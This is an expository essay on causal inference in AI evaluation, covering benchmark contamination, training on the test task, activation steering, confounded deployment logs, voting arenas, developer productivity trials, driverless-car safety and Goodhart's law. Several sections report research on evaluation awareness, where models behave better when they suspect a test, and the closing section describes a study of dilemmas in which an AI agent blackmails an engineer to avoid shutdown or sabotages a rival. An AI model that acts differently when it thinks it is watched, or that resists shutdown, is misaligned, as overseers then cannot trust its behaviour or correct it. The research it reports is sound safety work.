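An analyst who compares finished models has to guess how strongly hidden differences in training affect the result. Researchers can avoid this by experimenting on a single model. Because the model is a file, they can copy it, retrain the copies with one thing changed, such as the data, and run both on the same tasks as often as they like. Biologists and epidemiologists rarely have this option. Andersson could lengthen a widowbird's tail but couldn't raise the same bird twice, and an epidemiologist can't observe the same person both with and without 20 years of smoking.

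Such experiments require access to a model's weights or the money to train a new one, so outside researchers mostly experiment on small or openly available models.

### Measuring the effect of contamination

Contamination, the presence of benchmark material in a model's training data, can raise a score without making the model more capable. Comparing the model's accuracy on questions that were in its training data with its accuracy on questions that weren't may not isolate this effect, because the two groups may also differ in difficulty, format and popularity. Suppose 400 of the 500 questions in the training data are easy, because easy questions spread more widely online, but only 100 of the 500 questions outside it are. A model that answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, whether or not it has seen them, will score 80% on the first group and 50% on the second, a 30-point difference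 even though contamination has no effect.

Adjusting for difficulty is hard. If most models answer a question correctly because they saw it in training, an analyst who measures difficulty by their accuracy will rate the question as easy, and that rating is partly an effect of contamination. Exposure is also hard to establish, because a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations.

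In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) avoided these problems by creating new tasks and controlling which ones a model saw. Each of the 2,048 task families is a short piece of code with one value missing, such as the threshold in a database query. The model sees a meaningless key and four possible values. A private list pairs each key with the correct value, and nothing in the task reveals that value, so a model that has never seen the list can only guess. Singh ran the code with each of the four values and kept a family only if exactly one value always produced the right output.

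Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights alone. Adapter A learned the correct values for half of the families and adapter B learned them for the other half. Both also trained on the same background material. The effect of exposure is then:

Effect = average over families of (accuracy with the adapter that saw the family − accuracy with the adapter that didn't)

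The experiment compares each family with itself, so differences in difficulty between families can't produce the effect. If adapter A were better overall, that would inflate the effect in its half of the families and reduce it by the same amount in the other half.

The experiment covered two models and two programming languages, with three versions of every task. The original model and both adapters answered each version 16 times, for a total of 589,824 answers. The effects, in percentage points, were:

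| Model and language | Exact task | Reworded task | Task with renamed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

Without exposure, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. All 12 effects are clearly above zero, but they vary too much for anyone to correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard number of points. Gemma gained more than Mistral on SQL and less on Python.

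The effects may have survived rewording because the key stayed the same in every version, and a model could recall the value from it without recognising the rest of the task. Ordinary exam questions have no such key. The sizes of the effects also depend on Singh's choices, including how strongly to apply the adapters and how often to repeat each value in training (64 times).

### How much exposure does it take?

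Fisher objected to the evidence from heavy smokers because a common cause might also determine how much they smoked. The same objection applies to contamination in finished models, since a benchmark that appears often online is probably one that developers also care about and train for. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) removed this objection by setting the amount of contamination themselves. They trained dozens of small models from scratch, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training text. MATH is a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems.

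Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but scores jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the share solved fell to roughly zero however many copies a model had seen, which shows that the models had memorised solutions rather than learned mathematics. This contrasts with the effects that survived rewording in *LeakScale*, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. Singh's models were at least 20 times larger, learned the material after their main training, and had to recall one value instead of a whole solution.

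Later training and sampling choices changed the effect of having a given number of copies of the test set in the training data. Extra training on fresh text weakened the effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made models with fewer than ten copies better at predicting the test solutions, but made models with more than ten copies worse, apparently because they forgot what they had memorised. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly, roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution.

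Neither experiment shows how much contamination inflates the published score of a leading model. Singh notes that adapters trained on a concentrated list don't represent exposure scattered across the web. Schaeffer and colleagues did contaminate the main training data, but their largest model had only 344 million parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens. 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of those tokens. Reaching the same share of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 8B would take more than 200,000 copies. But the share may not be what matters, because larger models gained more from any given number of copies.

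### Training on the test task

A model's training can also prepare it for a type of test without including any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and consider it legitimate, unlike contamination. In late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as mixing questions and answers into the main training data. Outsiders can't measure how much of this training each model had, so they can't adjust for it statistically.

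The researchers divided 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. To give every model the same further practice, the researchers then trained all 56 on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, which left a gap of about half a point on each test that was no longer statistically significant.

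Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers gave practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the untrained copies, a gap slightly larger than the newer models' lead. In the second, both sets of copies had the same practice, and the difference disappeared.

The other experiment changed the test's format. Newer models had almost no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that don't show the model a list of options. Rewriting the same questions as multiple choice gave newer models a lead of 11 to 12 points. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain this lead, since the content was the same in both formats. Newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

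Differences between developers' models shrank too. Before the extra practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for their training compute.

The method depends on the extra practice being enough to make earlier differences in practice irrelevant. The training could also damage some of the newer models and hide a real advantage. At the standard learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights, accuracy fell in several models, all of them newer, and the researchers had to lower the rate. But when they chose the best rate for each newer model and left the older ones unchanged, the newer models only moved from half a point behind on MMLU to half a point ahead.

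In the causal diagram, practice is a mediator between a model's release date and its score. Equalising practice shows that the newer models' lead came from practice. The lead is still real and useful to someone who wants multiple-choice questions answered, and is misleading only as evidence of broader progress.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models trained to reason about mathematics. They found that the original method was sensitive to the choice of practice data, with one small model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems varying by more than 16 points between practice datasets. "The same practice" is therefore not one definite intervention, so consistency can fail.

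Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model is first trained on that question, then on the benchmark's questions, where it is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its attempts. Before this training, reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored on average 27 points higher than the base model. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead.

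Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the preparation is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and may teach the base model skills the other models had already learned. Scores were nearly the same on questions left out of the preparation, which is evidence against memorisation but not against this possibility. The experiment does show that the base model could catch up with very little outside help.

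### How much data does a task need?

Developers want to know how many examples a model needs to learn a task. Comparing common and rare tasks in the training data can mislead them, because common tasks may also be simpler or resemble other tasks. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* using artificial languages, which let them control every property of the data. Each language comes from an automaton, a simple machine that writes strings of symbols by moving at random between states. One automaton writes strings that either contain only the letter a or have an odd number of b's.

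Making the second kind of string more common also changes the average length of the strings, so if a model then gets better or worse at odd numbers of b's, the number of examples may not be the reason. The researchers therefore trained models on two kinds of dataset. For the correlational datasets, they generated data from many automata and recorded how often the task happened to occur. For the causal datasets, they forced each automaton to produce an exact number of occurrences. The correlational average for a given number of occurrences gives extra weight to automata that naturally produce that many, while the causal average keeps the original mix of automata, as the back-door formula does.

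The two methods gave different answers in all three of the study's settings. In one, which used many automata with different structures, the trend reversed. This could happen if, for example, the automata that produced more occurrences were also harder to learn, so that more data seemed to make performance worse.

The causal version also showed where more data would not help. With more examples of odd numbers of b's, the error of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, stopped falling. The error of an LSTM, an older type, fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. A developer who saw only the transformer's poor performance might have kept adding examples.

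Researchers cannot easily isolate how one feature of a human language affects how well models learn it. They have long debated whether languages such as Finnish and Turkish, which build long words from many small parts, are harder to learn. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, attribute the conflicting results to confounders, including how software splits words into tokens, how much text is available and which performance measure researchers use. An ideal experiment would need matching texts in many languages, and such texts are scarce.

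### Changing what happens inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also intervene while it is running. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a chosen direction, v, to the activations, h, at one point in the model:

h′ = h + λv

Here λ sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses whatever v represents. Researchers can find a direction for "this is a test", for example, by comparing the activations a model produces for test-like and realistic texts.

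Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and they may behave better when they do. A correlation between suspicion and good behaviour wouldn't show that suspicion causes it, since a crudely written harmful request could make a model both suspect a test and refuse. Steering avoids this problem by changing the model's internal state while keeping the request the same.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment of this kind that Anthropic ran before releasing the model in 2025. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model had become more aware of tests during its later training. Suppressing the internal directions linked to this awareness made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested, and sometimes made it give more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, reports that the rate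 of misaligned responses rose from 0% to 8%. Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made that model more willing to help people misuse it but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

These results show that changing the internal state can change behaviour. If steering changed only the model's belief that it was being tested, they would also supply part of a mechanism. But steering along the same direction might also affect refusal directly, and behaviour would then change even if the belief had no influence on it. In Woodward's terms, the intervention would affect the outcome by a route other than the trait.

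Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found such an overlap in the open model QwQ-32B. They looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, and held 5,000 of them at their average activity in the other sentences. Across the models they studied, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from between 13% and 52% to at most 1.4%, while changing random neurons had little effect.

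QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in responses that would never have mentioned a test. The missing text about testing explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals. The neurons feed directly into a direction associated with refusal. Preserving that part of their output restored about half of the lost refusals, while mentions of testing stayed rare. About half of the apparent effect of test awareness therefore came from altering refusal itself.

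The rest may depend on awareness that the model doesn't put into words, but this is hard to establish. The researchers estimated unspoken awareness with a probe, a formula that predicts from the activations whether a text is a test. Before the model had written anything, changing 30,000 of the test-related neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but changing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the fall may therefore have come from changing that many neurons, regardless of what they represent.

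Other experiments suggest that steering is less precise than its labels imply. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model with features related to flattery raised its awareness of evaluation about as much as steering with features related to scheming. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering along a single direction changed performance on three tasks at once, while random directions had no effect. Pushing the model towards "evaluation" made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, and pushing it towards "deployment" made it safer, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models behave well because they think they are being tested.

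Steering can also put a model into a state that it would never reach on its own. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the changes in activations that occur naturally when a model switches from one answer to another. The effective steering vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in one model and 26 times as large in another. Steering at the natural size had very little effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that strong steering can produce empty or meaningless output. Successful steering shows that researchers can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces it in the same way.

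### When the measurement misleads

Even an intervention that changes only what it should can give the wrong answer if the outcome measure is faulty. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) studied whether AI agents take the same steps when given the same task in different languages. The agents often began a non-English task by translating it into English. To test whether translating made their behaviour more consistent across languages, the researchers removed the translation tool from four models.

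When researchers removed the translation tool, agreement between languages rose in all four models, which suggested that translation had been making the agents less consistent. But removing the tool also shortened the agents' lists of actions, and short lists score higher on the measure of agreement. After comparing only lists of similar length, the researchers concluded that removing the tool had reduced agreement in three of the models. The evidence is clearest for Gemma-3-27B, where both methods of matching length showed a fall. For Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B, the two methods disagreed on average, and the conclusion is based on four of the six benchmarks.

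The correction has a weakness too, because removing the tool partly determines the length of the list. A run that stays long without the tool may be one in which the agent struggled, so matching it with a long run that had the tool may compare unlike cases. This problem can arise even in a controlled experiment if the analyst matches runs on something the intervention changed. Length also affected behaviour, not just the score. When Mukherjee and colleagues roughly tripled the average length, consistency between languages changed by 6 to 7 percentage points, but in opposite directions in the two models they tested.

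One of their interventions barely changed the trait it was meant to vary. They told two models to reason in the language of the task, to see whether this affected consistency. In tasks written in a non-Latin script, Gemma did so in 0.79% of responses and Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, in 0.08%. An analyst who didn't check these rates might have reported that the language of reasoning doesn't affect consistency, even though the experiment had barely varied the language.

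The scoring software caused another error. GPT-OSS-120B often described its actions in ordinary sentences instead of the required format, so the software found no actions in 76% of its runs and gave it an accuracy below 2%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy 26-fold. The examples caused the increase, but accuracy among the readable answers barely changed, so they had taught the model the format rather than improving its ability to do the tasks.

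## What confounds results from deployed systems?

Experimenters decide which tasks a model gets, but once it is in ordinary use, its users decide. Their choices can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while model B succeeds on 80% and 40%. A has a reputation for difficult work, so 80% of the tasks users send it are hard, while 80% of the tasks they send B are easy. The success rates in the logs are then:

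Model A: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%

Model B: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72%

A company that looked only at these totals would keep B, the worse model. If it assigned tasks to the two models at random, and half the tasks were easy, A would succeed on 70% of its tasks and B on 60%.

Difficulty is the confounder here. If the company had recorded difficulty, it could use the back-door formula to recover the 70% and 60% from the logs. But companies rarely have more than a rough proxy for it, such as prompt length.

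### When users choose the model

Users often rate the answers as well as choosing the model, which creates a second problem. Suppose half of all users are generous and give concise answers 9 out of 10 and long answers 8. The other half are strict and give concise answers 3 and long ones 6. Model A always writes concise answers and model B always writes long ones. If each user picks the model whose style they prefer, the average logged rating is 9 for A and 6 for B. If the company assigned the models at random, A would average 6 and B would average 7.

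*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how to correct for this confounding. In its causal diagram, the chosen model affects the output, the output affects the rating, and the user's hidden traits affect both the choice of model and the rating. A company can rerun every model on stored prompts to see what each would have written, but this doesn't show how a typical user would have rated the new answers. In the example, only generous users ever rated a concise answer.

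A small experiment that assigns models at random supplies the missing ratings. Let r(x, m) be the average rating in the experiment for output m in reply to prompt x. The value of model a is then:

E[Y | do(A=a)] = average over prompts x of (average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a writes when rerun on x)

In the example, r is 6 for concise answers and 7 for long ones, so the formula gives the correct values without using the log. Jin and Syrgkanis use the log only afterwards, to reduce random error, and no amount of logged data would make the comparison valid without the experiment.

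For models in the experiment, a plain average of each one's ratings would also be unbiased. Rerunning the models gets more information from a small experiment, because ratings of one model's answers help to score similar answers by another.

The diagram also fits the front-door method, with the output as the mediator, so in theory the log alone might be enough. But the formula needs ratings of the same output from different models, and two models almost never write the same long answer.

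The method rests on several assumptions:

- The experiment really does assign models at random.
- Rerunning a model produces what it would have written in real use. This fails if the stored prompt leaves out a document the model had retrieved, or if the provider has since updated the model.
- Users rate a given output the same way in the log, in the experiment and in later use. They might not if they know they are taking part in a test.
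- The model affects the rating only through its output. This fails if users see the model's name and favour the brand.
- The user's hidden traits don't affect the output, except through the stored prompt and the choice of model.
- The experiment's prompts come from the same population as the prompts the company cares about. Prompts from volunteers may not.

The assumption about hidden traits fails in conversations with several turns. A skilled programmer who spots a bug in the first answer will send a precise correction, and the second answer will be better because of the programmer's skill. Running another model on the stored conversation doesn't help, because the correction refers to a mistake that the other model might not have made.

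Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of using logged ratings to recommend a model, based on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, with simulated users and scores from an AI judge. They measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 logged ratings and only 20 randomized ones, the shortfall was 0.0170 using the randomized ratings alone and 0.0128 using the best method that included the logged ratings. With 200 randomized ratings, using them alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. The logged ratings alone also gave a shortfall of 0.0128, so confounding seems to have done little harm in this simulation, though it may do more when real users choose and rate models.

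### What wins a vote

Voting arenas such as LMArena avoid much of this problem by hiding the models' names until after the vote. On Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, 72% of decisive votes are between two models picked at random. But nobody randomizes how the answers look, so a voter may be responding to the layout rather than the content.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which converts wins and losses into ratings, and added terms for presentation:

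log odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + Σ_f γ_f(f_A − f_B)

Here β is each model's rating, f_A and f_B are the amounts of feature f in the two answers, and γ_f is the association between that feature and winning. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some answers lacked language measurements.

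| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

An 11% increase in the odds would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. Length itself had an association of +8.3%.

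The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to contain more bold text, headers and lists. Biologists who measured many parts of the same bird had the same problem, collinearity. Zilinskas and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate features that usually appear together in their data, so even the last column doesn't give the effect of adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer. Variety of vocabulary was easier to isolate because it was almost unrelated to length, and its association was +16.8%. However, answers full of technical terms also have a varied vocabulary, and voters may have liked such answers for being specific.

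Comparing answers from the same models removes some of the confounding. Without the rating terms, the association for bold text was +29.1% instead of +11.0%, because the models that voters prefer also tend to use more bold. The remaining association could still come from other differences between individual answers. For example, when a model refuses a request, its answer is likely to be short and plain, and it may lose the vote because it didn't help.

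Some arenas now publish rankings adjusted for style. LMArena began adjusting for length and formatting in 2024. In the French data, adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adding length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

Whether the adjusted ranking is better depends on why formatting wins votes. If voters reward bold text regardless of what the answer says, the adjustment removes a bias. But a good model may also help readers by organising its answer clearly. Formatting is then a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of what makes the model good. The same is true of length, since a longer answer may be more complete.

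Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with capability benchmarks, which involve no voting. If style were mostly a bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with the benchmarks than raw ones. Across 38 models, the correlation with Epoch AI's capabilities index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation on the six other benchmarks they could use, but the differences could all be due to chance. The benchmarks also don't measure everything that makes an answer useful to a reader.

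The association between bold text and winning was +15.8% when people voted after one message and +3.1% when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely on layout until they have better evidence about a model. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits. An arena could test this by showing the same content with randomly chosen formatting, much as Andersson altered the tails of his widowbirds.

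### Developers who would not work without AI

Claims that AI makes programmers more productive often rely on observational data. For example, the AI evaluation group METR (2026) reports that about 4% of code changes on GitHub come from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. This shows that people use the tool, but not how much code they would have written without it. Comparing its users with other programmers wouldn't show this either, because keen programmers may both adopt new tools early and write more code.

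The measure of productivity can also mislead, even in a randomized trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies, some randomized, in which AI raised output by 14 to 51%. Those studies counted lines of code, code changes or requests to merge them. AI could raise all three by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

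Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, measured time instead. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed on each one. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't affect what counted as a task. The effect is:

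S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

Over 246 tasks, S was +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%), so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so surveying them would have given the wrong direction for the effect.

The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, since they could choose not to. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from early 2025, on large projects they already knew well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other settings or later models.

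METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time when AI was allowed (interval −38% to +9%), and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

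Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, for an average saving of 23%. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks that AI would help most from a randomized trial, the average saving on the remaining 70 is about 11%. Randomizing those 70 tasks gives a correct estimate for them but understates the saving across all 100.

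Other problems arose after randomization. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the tasks they did finish without AI would be unusually quick, and AI would look less helpful than it was. Developers who ran AI agents also found it hard to report how long tasks took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

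METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which the researchers choose the tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers could then no longer withhold individual tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

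### Driverless cars and human drivers

Nobody randomly assigns journeys to driverless cars and human drivers, so comparisons of their safety rely on observational data. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That rate is 82% lower, and the rate of crashes involving serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

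Waymo compared its crash rates with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each county where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figures to allow for crashes that people never report to the police, an estimated 32% of the total.

Comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers depend heavily on where the humans drive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, compared Waymo with human drivers from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. For San Francisco, it put the human injury-crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, whereas Waymo's own study put it at 6.71. Allowing for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Most of the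 rest probably reflects location, because the independent study used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. The estimated reduction in injury crashes in the city was 76% in the independent study and 90% in Waymo's.

Reporting rules also differ. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its independent study, people fail to report around half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They concluded that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported only 22% of the 736 incidents they assessed from Waymo and other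 companies.

Comparing types of crash gives a more detailed test of whether better driving caused the difference. Waymo sorted its own crashes and human drivers' crashes into the same categories. Its injury crash rate was 96% lower for crashes between vehicles at intersections and 97% lower for single-vehicle crashes, but only 48% lower for front-to-rear crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. We would expect this pattern if better driving were the cause, because a careful driver has less control over the car behind. Underreporting of human crashes would not obviously produce it.

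Several differences remain between Waymo's driving and human driving. The mileage data for human drivers don't record the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. In the independent study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, the comparison understates their advantage. But 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more on slow roads, where crashes tend to be less severe, they would look safer.

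Human drivers also have older cars than Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims that accounted for this, using 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

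The figures for human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This isn't a bias if the question is what happens when Waymo's cars replace average drivers. But the 82% reduction doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver, and nobody has the mileage data to calculate that.

Human drivers' injury-crash rate is 5.6 times Waymo's (3.77/0.67). By Cornfield's inequality, a dangerous condition could explain the whole difference only if it were at least 5.6 times as common in human driving as in Waymo's and multiplied the risk of an injury crash by at least 5.6. Night driving and older cars don't come close to meeting these conditions. The inequality doesn't cover errors in counting crashes or differences in how many people are in the car.

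Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to hurt in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes from several companies, most of them Waymo's. Among the more serious ones, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This adjustment is imperfect because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

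Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. Having nobody at the wheel is part of being driverless, so it is a mediator, and fewer people at risk is a real benefit for anyone counting injuries per mile. But that benefit isn't evidence that the car drives well, and it shrinks if empty taxis add traffic. Waymo notes that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and the rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated was also 82% lower, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

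Jang also found that towing records, which analysts often use to identify serious crashes, can exaggerate the severity of driverless cars' crashes. In 791 crashes, only the automated vehicle needed towing, while in 159 the other vehicle did. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only towing of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

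The results apply to the places and cars in the data. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in five areas with little snow and pools many versions of the company's software. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because those companies don't publish enough mileage data.

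## Does training a system on the measured trait improve the outcome?

A trait that helps a company choose between finished systems may not be worth changing in any of them.

In the worked example, reasoning length and success at office tasks correlate at 0.56 only because general capability (C) raises both. Suppose a company tries 100 of these models and keeps the one with the longest reasoning. If the traits follow bell curves, the highest of 100 values averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen model's expected success is therefore 0.56 × 2.5 = 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting for long reasoning works because the chosen model is probably also very capable, with an expected C of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 standard deviations above the mean.

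Training an average model to reason 2.5 standard deviations longer, without making it more capable, would gain nothing.

Training the trait also makes it less useful for choosing between models. If developers lengthen their models' reasoning by amounts unrelated to capability, and these amounts vary as much as the original lengths did, the correlation falls to 0.56/√2, or about 0.40. Picking the model with the longest reasoning out of 100 then gains only about 1.0 standard deviation.

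### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

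*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, two of which can occur without an intervention. In the regressional form, ranking systems by an imperfect measure ranks them partly by the measure's error. This is why the chosen model is 2.5 standard deviations ahead in reasoning length but only 1.4 in success. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest form to deal with, since an evaluator who knows the correlation can lower their expectations to match. In the extremal form, the highest scorer lies outside the range where the correlation held. For example, long reasoning might go with success up to a point and with aimless repetition beyond it.

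Choosing the top-scoring model can also fail because of rare, large errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further becomes useless or harmful. Suppose one model in 100 has a logging fault that adds ten standard deviations to its recorded reasoning length. About 63% of batches of 100 models will contain at least one faulty model, and a faulty model will come top in those batches. The expected gain from choosing then falls from 1.4 to about 0.6.

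The causal form of Goodhart's law requires somebody to intervene. Training an average model to write more without making it more capable would increase length but not success, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Training that makes the model more capable would increase length and success, because capability causes both.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to reward length. If optimising against that model lengthens answers without adding information, the answers get longer but no better. Picking the longest of several existing answers would still tend to select an informative one.

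In the adversarial form, somebody else manipulates the measure. A developer who knows that customers choose models by reasoning length can pad its model's reasoning. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared several ways of improving the same test score. The test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. The measured trait is how often a model does these things. The outcome that matters is its general behaviour, which the researchers estimated with a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations.

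They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training. Anthropic had trained the underlying model before it published the dilemmas, so the model couldn't have read about them. The rates are averages over the three kinds of dilemma:

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
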